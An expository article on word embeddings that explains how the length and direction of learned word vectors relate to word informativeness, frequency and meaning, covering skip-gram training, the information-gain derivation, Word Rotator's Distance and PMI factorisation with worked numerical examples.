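# What the length and direction of learned word vectors say about words, and whether they can be used in explanation

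## What a word vector is, and what its length and direction are

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer system that handles language. A training procedure sets the numbers, typically a few hundred per word, by having the system predict which words occur near which others in a large collection of text (a corpus). Word vectors came into wide use after 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google released the program word2vec. Large language models still begin by looking up each piece of text in a table of such vectors.

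A vector has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Many researchers interpret the two separately, taking a word vector's length to show how important or informative the word is and its direction to show what the word means. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) lists this among the particularly interesting empirical findings about word vectors, citing papers as far back as Schakel and Wilson (2015). Other researchers suspect that lengths and angles mostly reflect how often a word occurred, or arbitrary choices in the training setup. The disagreement matters most when people use length and direction to explain something, such as why two texts count as similar or why a model gave a particular answer.

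### Meaning from neighbours

Word vectors rest on an idea from the 1950s called the distributional hypothesis, which says that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credit it to the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words ("eye", "examined"). For example, suppose someone who doesn't know the word "ongchoi" reads that it is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice. If they have seen "spinach" and "chard" in similar contexts, they will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. The guess is about right, since ongchoi is also called water spinach.

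A program can make the same guess by counting. Jurafsky and Martin print these counts from Wikipedia, where each number is how often the column word occurred close to the row word:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, and the rows for "digital" and "information" have a similar pattern of counts. Dividing a row of the full table by its total gives the word's co-occurrence distribution, the probabilities of the words near it. A full row has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero. Learned vectors have far fewer entries, between 50 and 1,000, but the individual entries have no clear interpretation, so readers can only interpret the vectors' geometry.

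### Length, direction and cosine

The length of a vector $w$ with entries $w_1, \dots, w_d$ is its norm, $|w| = \sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2}$. Dividing every entry by the norm gives a vector of length 1 that represents the direction of $w$. The dot product of two vectors $w$ and $c$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, $w \cdot c = w_1c_1 + \dots + w_dc_d$. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to -1 (opposite directions).

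Let $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0.5, 0)$. The norm of $u$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ and the norm of $v$ is 0.5. Their dot product is $3 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0 = 1.5$, so their cosine is $1.5 / (5 \times 0.5) = 0.6$. Doubling $u$ to $(6, 8)$ doubles the dot product to 3 and the norm of $u$ to 10, so the cosine is still $3 / (10 \times 0.5) = 0.6$.

Jurafsky and Martin recommend the cosine because a frequent word has a long count vector, which makes its raw dot products high whatever the word means. The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996, and with "cherry" it is 0.018. Their point about frequency applies to count vectors, whose entries grow as a word occurs more often. Learned vectors are not guaranteed to be longer for more frequent words.

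Dividing a vector by its length can also discard useful information. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, points out that a weak and a strong response to a medical treatment might show similar relative patterns but differ greatly in biological significance. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether the length of a word vector is a signal or a nuisance.

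### How training moves a vector

The vectors are the rows of a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, with one row per word. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, describes looking up a word's row as a multiplication. The word enters the network as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and multiplying that list by the table gives the word's row. The rows start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps.

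*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the word2vec method that most concerns the debate. SGNS learns to classify word pairs as real or random. If the corpus contains the phrase "apricot jam", then (apricot, jam) is a real pair. To make random pairs, the program draws $k$ random words, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and pairs each with "apricot".

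Every word gets two vectors for this purpose: a word vector $w$, for when it is the word under study, and a context vector $c$, for when it appears as a neighbour. The estimated probability that a pair is real is $\sigma(w \cdot c)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For each real pair, training tries to maximise

$$\log \sigma(w \cdot c_{\text{real}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-w \cdot c_{\text{random},i}).$$

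The goal is to make the dot product of "apricot" with "jam" large and its dot products with the random words small. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real pair are useful for small corpora, and that as few as 2 to 5 are enough for large ones.

One training step changes the word vector as follows, with $\eta$ a small step size:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \Big( [\sigma(w \cdot c_{\text{real}}) - 1]\, c_{\text{real}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(w \cdot c_{\text{random},i})\, c_{\text{random},i} \Big).$$

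The term in square brackets is the prediction error. Suppose the program gives (apricot, jam) a probability of 0.5. The error is -0.5, and the step adds half of jam's context vector, times $\eta$, to apricot's word vector. If the probability were already 0.99, the step would add only a hundredth of jam's context vector, times $\eta$. For each random word, the step subtracts that word's context vector, scaled by $\eta$ and by the probability the program wrongly gives the word. Rong compares the process to strings that drag each vector back and forth between its neighbours until the positions settle, but cautions that "closer" here means a larger dot product, not a smaller distance.

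The training objective uses dot products rather than cosines, so a vector's length affects the predictions during training. If $u$ from the example above is a word vector and $v$ is a context vector, doubling $u$ raises the probability of the pair from 0.82 to 0.95, although the angle between them stays the same. Comparing words by cosine after training ignores this effect of length.

Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, offer a reason for using two vectors per word that the original papers do not give. The word "dog" seldom appears next to itself, so the pair (dog, dog) should score low. If a single vector $v$ represented "dog" both as a word and as a context, the score would be $v \cdot v$, the squared norm, which can never be negative. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, tested the single-vector version by measuring how well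 cosine distances between vectors matched human ratings of word pairs. The correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.50 on the standard list MEN and from 0.30 to 0.17 on SimLex-999. After ordinary training with two vectors, users either keep only the word vectors or add each word's two vectors together.

Frequency affects SGNS through two further settings. Mikolov and colleagues draw the random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which selects rare words slightly more often than their raw frequency would. They also delete occurrences of frequent words at random before training, with probability $1 - \sqrt{t/f}$, where $f$ is the word's share of the corpus and $t$ is about 0.00001. A word that makes up one percent of the text loses about 97 percent of its occurrences. They kept both formulas because they worked well in tests, and did not derive either one. Both settings change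 how often training updates a given vector.

Goldberg and Levy asked in 2014 why this produces vectors that match meaning, and answered, "Good question. We don't really know." One explanation is that training moves the vectors of words that share many contexts toward the same context vectors, and so toward each other, but Goldberg and Levy called this "very hand-wavy" and asked for something more formal.

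### The two tables of a language model

A language model estimates the probability of the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It too has two tables. The input embeddings turn each token of the text into a vector. Many layers of computation then mix these vectors, so that the vector at each position comes to depend on the surrounding text. The output embeddings turn the last of these hidden vectors, $h$, back into predictions: the score of token $k$ is the dot product of $h$ with that token's output vector $v_k$, sometimes plus a constant, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities,

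$$p(k) = \frac{e^{v_k \cdot h}}{\sum_x e^{v_x \cdot h}}.$$

Models of this kind usually also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a hidden vector to a standard size before the next computation.

Press and Wolf showed that, in the recurrent networks of their day, each training step changes every row of the output table but only the current word's row in the input table. A rare word's input vector therefore changes only a few times during training, which is one way a word's frequency can affect its vector.

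Weight tying means using one table of vectors for both input and output. It had hurt word2vec, but it helped Press and Wolf's language models, where the layers in between separate the two roles. On a standard test text, tying cut their large model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 78.4 to 74.3 and its size from 66 million to 51 million parameters.

Some later models tie their input and output tables and others keep them separate, roughly according to size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models tie their tables up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion upward, while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 keep them separate at every size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. A claim about a model's token vectors is therefore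 incomplete unless it specifies which table they come from.

Lopardo and colleagues also compared the tied table of one small model, OLMo-1B, with the separate input and output tables of a related model from another training run. When they compared each token's raw vectors across the two models, the average cosine was only 0.014 for the output table and 0.001 for the input table. After the best rotation of one space onto the other, the averages rose to 0.67 and 0.42. Rotating a whole table changes every entry but preserves every norm and every cosine within it. The entries therefore depend largely on the particular training run, while some of the geometry carries over, at least between these two runs, which also differed in their training data.

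### What an explanation might explain

People use vector geometry to explain at least three different things, and evidence for one does not transfer to the others.

One is a word's role in a corpus. For example, "the" appears near almost any word, while the name of a rare animal appears near a much narrower set. This is a claim about text that anyone can check by counting, and a vector is at best a convenient summary of the counts.

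Another is a similarity score between texts. Kulkarni imagines a search system that gives "cancer therapy" and "tumor treatment" a cosine of 0.8, and "cancer therapy" and "weather forecast" a cosine of 0. The score is calculated from the geometry of the vectors, so an explanation in terms of lengths and angles refers to what produces the score, though it may still be wrong to treat the score as a measure of meaning.

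A model's prediction is the hardest thing to explain, because dozens of layers may lie between the input table and the output, and a striking pattern in the table may not affect the output. Researchers often explain a prediction with an attribution, a score for how much each input word contributed to the output. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model's computation actually depends on.

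The word "information" can obscure these differences. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to what the reader can compute. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, by contrast, intercepted messages in cipher carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they are nearly useless to anyone else.

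Xu and colleagues therefore begin by fixing a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader may use. The uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when predicting $Y$ from $X$. Usable information is the drop in that uncertainty from seeing $X$ at all:

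$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \text{nothing}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information. For a limited reader, decrypting a message creates usable information, even though it adds none in Shannon's sense. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative". This matters for word vectors because the same table can be informative to a reader who may look only at norms and useless to one who may look only at cosines, or the reverse.

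If a simple rule can pick out proper nouns from the norms of their vectors, then the norms hold information about proper nouns that someone with that rule can use. This doesn't show that the model's own predictions depend on the norms, since a later layer may rescale the vectors and remove the differences in norm. A model may also rely on a pattern too intricate for the chosen rule to extract.

One view is that a vector's length reflects how informative its word is, so words that do more to narrow down what appears around them have longer vectors. Another is that direction represents meaning, so the angle between two vectors shows how similar the words are, regardless of the vectors' lengths. Sceptics argue that the training setup makes lengths and angles partly arbitrary, so some of what people read in them does not reflect the words. On the strictest view of explanation, even a length or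 angle that does reflect the language explains a model's output only if there is evidence that the model uses it.

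## The case that a vector's length shows how much its word tells us

*Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (Schakel and Wilson, 2015) gave evidence that the length of a word's vector depends on how similar the word's contexts are to one another, as well as on how often the word occurs. People on word2vec's discussion forum had disagreed about this soon after word2vec came out, with some arguing that length reflects only frequency. The paper proposed using length, together with frequency, to measure how significant a word is in a corpus.

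### Long and short vectors in physics abstracts

Schakel and Wilson trained SGNS on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 papers in theoretical high-energy physics. This is a small corpus, with 3.2 million words and punctuation marks. Each vector had 100 entries, and the program went through the text 20 times. These are some of the resulting lengths:

| Word | Length of vector | Uses in the corpus |
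|---|---|---|
| june | 5.95 | 73 |
| september | 5.54 | 51 |
| october | 3.83 | 11 |
| black | 3.24 | 6,011 |
| may | 2.23 | 2,229 |
| one | 1.82 | 6,440 |
| the | 1.49 | 257,866 |

Month names in these abstracts give the date of the conference or school where someone presented the paper. "May" is the exception because it is usually an auxiliary verb. It occurs about thirty times as often as "june", but its vector is less than half as long.

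Schakel and Wilson explain the difference by averaging. During training, each occurrence of a word moves its vector toward the context vectors of its neighbours. These movements add up when the neighbours are always similar, but partly cancel when they conflict, so the vector becomes a kind of weighted average that gets shorter as the word appears in more varied contexts. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only 0.71, and the average of (1, 0) and (-1, 0) has length zero. "The" appears next to almost everything, and its vector's length of 1.49 is close to 1.37, the length of the average of all the vectors in the vocabulary.

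"June" and "may" differ in frequency as well as in their contexts, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of context. "Black" and "one" make a cleaner comparison because they are about equally frequent. "Black" occurs mostly in "black holes", and its vector is almost twice as long as the vector for "one". Schakel and Wilson also plotted classes of words. Function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, had short vectors, and proper nouns had clearly longer ones, at least among words with enough uses. To their surprise, verbs overlapped with function words. They judged all this from the plots, without a statistical test.

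The "significant" words here, those with long vectors, are words with distinctive surroundings, which need not be the words that matter most to the topic. The longest vectors overall belonged to "school" (5.97), "june" and "conference" (5.89), none of which is a physics term. A plain frequency list without function words starts with "theory", "field", "gauge" and "string", and it summarises the subject much better. Among the more frequent words, the longest vectors belonged to words like "inflation" and "holes", which come from general relativity, a subject at the edge of this corpus.

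Length also depended on frequency itself. Across the whole vocabulary, the average length rose up to about 30 uses and then fell. Schakel and Wilson attribute the fall to averaging over the more varied contexts that frequent words tend to have. They attribute the rise to the tendency of a rare word to appear in only one kind of context, so that each further use makes its vector longer. The months other than May fit this account. For example, "october", with 11 uses, had a much shorter vector than "june", with 73.

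Oyama and colleagues instead attribute the rise to stopping training too early, which tends to leave the learned numbers small. They trained SGNS on a copy of Wikipedia with 2.4 billion tokens. After 10 passes through the text, words with fewer than 100 uses had shorter vectors, in a curve of the same shape as Schakel and Wilson's. In Oyama and colleagues' setup, a word vector starts with a length of only about 0.02, and a rare word gets few updates to lengthen it. If they are right, only the falling half of the curve reflects how people use words, because the rising half depends on how long the model was trained.

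### Information gain

Averaging is a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't predict how long a given vector should be. Oyama and colleagues derived a formula that predicts this length from the word's information gain, which measures how much the word changes the probabilities of the words around it.

Let $p(s)$ be the share of the corpus that consists of the word $s$, and let $p(s \mid t)$ be the probability that a word near $t$ is $s$. The information gain of $t$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

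$$\mathrm{KL}(t) = \sum_s p(s \mid t) \log \frac{p(s \mid t)}{p(s)}.$$

Suppose a language has only two possible neighbours, equally common overall. A word that leaves the odds at 50:50 has an information gain of zero. A word that shifts them to 60:40 has a gain of 0.02, and one that shifts them to 90:10 has a gain of 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

On text8, a standard English corpus of 17 million tokens, the information gain of "the" was 0.04. The gain of "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, was 10.31, although chance inflates the figure for rare words. The average information gain over all words, weighted by frequency, is the mutual information between a word and its neighbour, a standard quantity in information theory. Each word's gain multiplied by its relative frequency is therefore its contribution to the mutual information.

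Oyama and colleagues also checked whether information gain matches what people consider important. They took 15 collections of documents for which people had chosen keywords, and ranked the words of each document by information gain multiplied by the number of uses. In 10 collections, this ranking placed the chosen keywords higher than ranking by number of uses alone did. It placed them lower in the other five, three of which consisted of short abstracts. They didn't test vector length in this way, because a single document is too short to train vectors on.

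### From information gain to length

The derivation starts from what SGNS would learn if training were perfect. Write $w_t$ for the word vector of $t$ and $c_s$ for the context vector of a possible neighbour $s$. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the program draws $s$ as a random word, and let $k$ be the number of random words per real pair. Among the training pairs for $t$, real pairs with $s$ occur in proportion to $p(s \mid t)$ and random ones in proportion to $k\,q(s)$. The best possible estimate of the probability that a pair is real is therefore

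$$\sigma(w_t \cdot c_s) = \frac{p(s \mid t)}{p(s \mid t) + k\,q(s)}.$$

Solving for $p(s \mid t)$ gives

$$p(s \mid t) = k\,q(s)\,e^{w_t \cdot c_s}.$$

This is an instance of an exponential family, a class of probability distributions with convenient properties. In general, any vector $w$, whether or not it belongs to a word, defines a distribution over neighbours,

$$p(s \mid w) = q(s)\,e^{w \cdot c_s - \psi(w)}, \qquad \psi(w) = \log \sum_s q(s)\,e^{w \cdot c_s},$$

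where $\psi(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a perfectly trained word vector, $\psi(w_t) = -\log k$. The convenient property is that the derivatives of $\psi$ describe the context vectors. Its first derivative, $\eta(w)$, is the average context vector when neighbours follow $p(s \mid w)$. Its second derivative, $G(w)$, is their covariance matrix, which records how far the context vectors spread in each direction.

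Now suppose that some vector $w_0$ reproduces the overall word distribution $p(s)$. Putting $w_t$ and $w_0$ into the definition of information gain yields

$$\mathrm{KL}(t) = (w_t - w_0) \cdot \eta(w_t) - \psi(w_t) + \psi(w_0).$$

The next step approximates $\psi(w_0)$ by a second-order expansion around $w_t$:

$$\psi(w_0) \approx \psi(w_t) + (w_0 - w_t) \cdot \eta(w_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_0 - w_t)^\top G\,(w_0 - w_t).$$

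When this replaces $\psi(w_0)$ in the line above, everything cancels except the last term, which leaves

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(t) \approx (w_t - w_0)^\top G\,(w_t - w_0).$$

At this level of accuracy, one can calculate $G$ at $w_0$ instead of $w_t$. $G$ is then the covariance of the context vectors over the whole corpus, $G = \sum_s p(s)(c_s - \bar{c})(c_s - \bar{c})^\top$, where $\bar{c}$ is their frequency-weighted average.

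Training doesn't produce $w_0$, so Oyama and colleagues replace it with $\bar{w}$, the frequency-weighted average of all the word vectors. This is reasonable because $p(s)$ is itself the frequency-weighted average of the distributions $p(s \mid t)$. The result is

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(t) \approx |\tilde{w}_t|^2, \qquad \tilde{w}_t = G^{1/2}(w_t - \bar{w}).$$

Twice the information gain is roughly the squared length of the word vector, after subtracting the average vector and rescaling by the spread of the context vectors. This resembles whitening, which centres a set of vectors and rescales them so that every direction has equal variance. Here the word vectors are rescaled by the context vectors' spread rather than their own, so they won't necessarily end up with equal variance in every direction.

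There is a simpler way to see what this squared length measures. It equals

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\big[(w_t - \bar{w}) \cdot (c_s - \bar{c})\big]^2,$$

which is the variance of the centred word's dot products with the context vectors. If a word has nearly the same dot product with every neighbour, it does nothing to favour one neighbour over another, and both the variance and the information gain are near zero. If its dot products are very uneven, it strongly favours some neighbours, and both are large.

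### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes perfect training, which never happens exactly. It also assumes that some vector reproduces the overall word distribution. Oyama and colleagues consider this second assumption safe for SGNS because the most frequent words have an information gain close to zero, so their vectors nearly reproduce that distribution. To justify using $\bar{w}$, they treat the vectors' entries as independent random numbers in a high-dimensional space, which is a simplification.

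The second-order expansion is the most delicate step because it is accurate only when $w_t$ is close to $w_0$. In the language with two neighbours, if the neighbours have one-dimensional context vectors of 1 and -1, then $w_0 = 0$ and $G = 1$. A word that shifts the odds to 60:40 then has a vector of 0.20, whose square, 0.041, is close to twice the word's information gain, 0.040. A word that shifts the odds to 90:10 has a vector of 1.10, whose square is 1.21, but twice its information gain is only 0.74.

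So the approximation is good for uninformative words but can be poor for informative ones. Oyama and colleagues' argument from high dimensions implies that every word's information gain is small, but the measured values on text8 go up to 11.31. For words with distinctive contexts, the case therefore depends more on the measured fit than on the proof.

### How well the formula fits

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8 for 100 passes, far more than is usual, and compared each word's squared norm, without centring or rescaling, with its information gain, calculated directly from co-occurrence counts. For words with more than 1,000 uses, a straight line accounted for 83 percent of the variation (an R-squared of 0.831). The logarithm of a word's frequency gave an R-squared of only about 0.4, as did the entropy of its co-occurrence distribution, which measures how evenly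 its neighbours spread over the vocabulary. Frequency alone therefore can't account for the fit, at least among common words.

The line covers only 1,820 of the 254,000 words in the vocabulary. Oyama and colleagues left out the rest because both quantities are unstable for rarely used words. Frequency also distorts both quantities most for these words, and the researchers ran separate tests that correct for this distortion.

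They also tested the theoretical formulas. If a formula were exact, the line relating its two sides would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.909 when they estimated $w_0$ from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and", and 1.384 when they used $\bar{w}$. They describe both as close to 1, although 1.384 is 38% above it. Still, the slope for raw norms was 0.048, so centring and rescaling by $G$ bring the numbers to roughly the right scale.

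The linear fit depends on the amount of training. On Wikipedia, it reappeared after 100 passes, which took about eight days of processor time, but not after 10. Few users train for that long, but Oyama and colleagues also found a linear relationship among words with at least 10,000 uses in two sets of vectors that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia, one for 5 passes and one for 2. Very frequent words seem to get enough updates even in a short run.

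The derivation concerns the norm after centring and rescaling, so it doesn't explain why raw norms work as well as they do. It would apply to raw norms only if the average vector were small and the context vectors spread about equally in all directions. The difference between the two norms matters because the rescaled norm depends only on dot products, so it stays the same under some changes to the tables that would alter every raw norm.

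CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, is an extreme case because it scales every vector to a length of 1, so raw length cannot distinguish one vector from another. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) uses the same kind of derivation to estimate how much an image changes the probabilities of captions. The estimate is proportional to $(v_i - \bar{v})^\top G\,(v_i - \bar{v})$, where $v_i$ is the image's vector, $\bar{v}$ is the average image vector and $G$ is the covariance of the caption vectors. The estimated information gain therefore depends on how far the image's vector is from the average, with distance weighted by $G$.

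### Longer vectors weigh more in a sum

A separate argument for the importance of length comes from how people use word vectors. A common way to represent a sentence is to add up or average the vectors of its words. Two sentences count as similar if the cosine between their vectors is high. This method works surprisingly well. In *Word Rotator's Distance*, Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) point out that a long vector affects the direction of the sum more than a short one, so the method gives some words more weight than others even though it seems to treat them all equally.

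The vectors (3, 4) and (0.5, 0) have lengths 5 and 0.5. Their sum, (3.5, 4), has a cosine of 0.997 with the long vector and 0.66 with the short one. If we divide each vector by its length before adding, the sum has a cosine of 0.89 with both. So if adding raw vectors gives good results, length may be a sensible weight for each word.

Yokoi and colleagues tested this on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. They added up the word vectors of each sentence, once with their original lengths and once with every vector scaled to length 1. They used three standard sets of vectors: word2vec, GloVe (which learns from a table of co-occurrence counts) and fastText (which also uses parts of words). Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.72 to 0.63 for word2vec, from 0.54 to 0.46 for GloVe and from 0.70 to 0.56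 for fastText.

This is good evidence that weighting words by vector length works better than weighting them equally. It doesn't show that length works better than other unequal weights, such as a simple function of frequency.

### Word Rotator's Distance

Yokoi and colleagues also built a similarity measure that uses length and direction for separate purposes. It modifies Word Mover's Distance, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2015. The 2015 method treats each sentence as a set of equal piles of earth, one per word, and finds the way to turn one sentence's piles into the other's that moves the earth the least total distance. The distance between two words is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their vectors.

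Straight-line distance mixes up length and direction. For two vectors $w$ and $w'$,

$$|w - w'|^2 = (|w| - |w'|)^2 + 2\,|w|\,|w'|\,(1 - \cos(w, w')).$$

Two words with similar directions can be far apart because their lengths differ. In the word2vec vectors that Yokoi and colleagues used, "noodle" was closer to "snack" (3.39) than to "pho", a Vietnamese noodle dish (3.52). Cosine distance, $1 - \cos$, gave a more sensible order, placing "noodle" closer to "pho" (0.43) than to "snack" (0.58).

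Word Rotator's Distance makes the size of each word's pile proportional to its vector's length, and uses the cosine distance as the cost of moving. For sentences with word vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and $w'_1, \dots, w'_m$, it is

$$\min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(w_i, w'_j)\big),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from word $i$ to word $j$. The amounts leaving word $i$ must add up to $|w_i|$ divided by the total length of the vectors in its sentence, and likewise for the amounts arriving at each word of the other sentence. If a sentence has two words with vectors of length 3 and 1, for example, they get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

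The table gives 100 times the correlation with the human ratings on STS-B. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "of". The frequency formula is smooth inverse frequency, which gives a word the weight $a/(a + p)$, where $p$ is the word's share of the text and $a$ is 0.001.

| Method | GloVe | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Mover's Distance | 65.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Word Rotator's Distance | 67.7 | 70.9 | 69.3 |
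| Word Mover's Distance, no stop words | 75.4 | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| Word Rotator's Distance, no stop words | 74.4 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| Word Mover's Distance, weights from frequency formula | 75.4 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Word Rotator's Distance, lengths multiplied by frequency formula | 76.1 | 75.0 | 76.9 |

The last row also includes a correction that removes directions common to most words from the vectors. This correction alone changed the scores by less than 0.6.

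Word Rotator's Distance beat the older method with all three sets of vectors. But keeping the older method and deleting stop words improved scores more than switching to the new method did. With stop words deleted, the new method led by only a point or two, and with GloVe it fell behind. Length seems to help here largely by giving less weight to words like "the", and deleting a short list of such words works just as well.

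The frequency formula is a harder test for the claim that length is a good measure of importance, because it uses only how often a word occurs. The older method scored 3 to 8 points higher with weights from this formula than Word Rotator's Distance did with raw lengths. Multiplying the lengths by the formula gave scores about 1 to 2 points higher than the formula alone. This suggests that length adds a little to what frequency provides, though some of that gain may come from using the cosine as the cost.

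Results on other collections were mixed. On a set of Twitter messages, Word Rotator's Distance scored 56.7 against 44.3 with fastText vectors, but with GloVe vectors it scored 43.9 against 45.0. Yokoi and colleagues report that plain addition did better than their method on SICK-R, where they think capturing a sentence's general topic is enough.

In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) describe a system that learns suitable lengths directly. They started from a large neural network that converts sentences to vectors. For each of 150,000 words, they ran 100 sentences containing the word through the network and averaged the vectors it produced at the word's position, which gave the word one fixed vector. They then adjusted these fixed vectors until the cosine between two sentences' averaged word vectors matched the network's own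 similarity score for those sentences. Training lengthened and shortened vectors according to how much each word affects the meaning of a sentence, although nothing in the procedure requires rare or informative words to have long vectors.

Wada and colleagues think the effect is similar to that of the frequency formula but more refined. The averaged vectors reached a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings on STS-B, compared with 0.86 for the large network and 0.57 for fastText.

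### Training methods that reverse the pattern

Most of the evidence linking vector length to information gain comes from SGNS and closely related methods. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue that some other training methods give longer vectors to less informative words.

The SGNS formula, $p(s \mid t) = k\,q(s)\,e^{w_t \cdot c_s}$, shows why. The factor $q(s)$ already makes frequent neighbours more probable, so the vectors only have to express how a particular word changes those probabilities. Other models, such as a language model whose softmax has no added constants, make the probability of a word proportional to $e^{w \cdot c}$ alone. The vectors then have to account for frequency too, so a frequent word needs a high dot product in almost every context. In a model of this kind by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, the squared norm of a word vector increases with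 the logarithm of the word's frequency, so "the" has a long vector.

For models that do include word frequency as a factor, Yokoi and colleagues prove a refined version of the information-gain result. It uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from $p(s)$ to $p(s \mid t)$, and assumes that each word has the same vector whether it is the target word or part of the context. Ordinary SGNS doesn't meet that assumption because it learns two vectors per word.

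They also tried to give existing vectors the property that the theory describes. Standard whitening calculates the average and spread of the vectors as if every word were equally common, while their version weights each word by its frequency. Among the 500 most frequent words in GloVe, their version gave rarer words longer vectors, and standard whitening did not. On STS-B, their version raised the score of GloVe's averaged vectors from 46.2 to 66.9, compared with 52.2 for standard whitening. For word2vec, it raised the score from 57.0 to 66.5, while standard whitening lowered it slightly, to 56.0. Whitening also changes the angles between vectors, so these gains can't be attributed to length alone.

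## The case that a vector's direction shows what its word means

The usual argument for reading meaning in directions is that words with similar neighbours end up with vectors that point the same way. Goldberg and Levy had found this argument too informal, and later in 2014 they made part of it precise. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that SGNS compresses a table, already well known to language researchers, of how strongly each pair of words is associated.

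### The table behind the vectors

Each cell of the table contains a pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word $t$ and a possible neighbour $s$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t, s) = \log \frac{p(s \mid t)}{p(s)}.$$

The PMI is zero if $s$ appears near $t$ exactly as often as expected by chance, 0.69 if it appears twice as often as expected, and negative if it appears less often than expected. A word's information gain is the average of its PMI values, weighted by how often each neighbour occurs near it, so the arguments for length and direction are both based on PMI values.

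The link to SGNS follows from the formula for perfect training, $p(s \mid t) = k\,q(s)\,e^{w_t \cdot c_s}$. Suppose the program draws its random words in proportion to their plain frequency, so that $q(s) = p(s)$. Dividing by $p(s)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$w_t \cdot c_s = \mathrm{PMI}(t, s) - \log k.$$

The dot product of each word vector and context vector therefore has a target value, the pair's PMI minus a constant. Training is a search for two narrow tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose dot products reproduce the full table of target values. This is called factorising the table.

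If two words have the same PMI with every neighbour, their vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector. The two vectors are then identical, as long as the context vectors don't all lie in a smaller subspace. Words with similar PMI values get similar vectors, at least if the context vectors spread out reasonably evenly.

Here is a small invented corpus with three words and two possible neighbours:

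| | near "cup" | near "road" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| tea | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| truck | 8 | 52 | 60 |

"Cup" and "road" each make up half of the 120 neighbours. "Cup" makes up 90 percent of the neighbours of "coffee", so the PMI of that pair is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$. The PMI of "coffee" with "road" is $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. The same calculation for "tea" gives 0.47 with "cup" and -0.92 with "road", and for "truck" it gives -1.32 with "cup" and 0.55 with "road".

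With one random word per real pair ($k = 1$), the constant $\log k$ is zero. If the context vectors are (1, 0) for "cup" and (0, 1) for "road", the word vectors that fit the table are

- coffee: (0.59, -1.61)
- tea: (0.47, -0.92)
- truck: (-1.32, 0.55)

The cosine between the vectors for "coffee" and "tea" is 0.99, and between those for "coffee" and "truck" it is -0.68. "Coffee" occurs twice as often as "tea", but PMI divides that difference out. The vector for "coffee" is longer (1.71 against 1.03) because its neighbours are more one-sided. Other pairs of tables fit the same PMI values equally well but can give different cosines.

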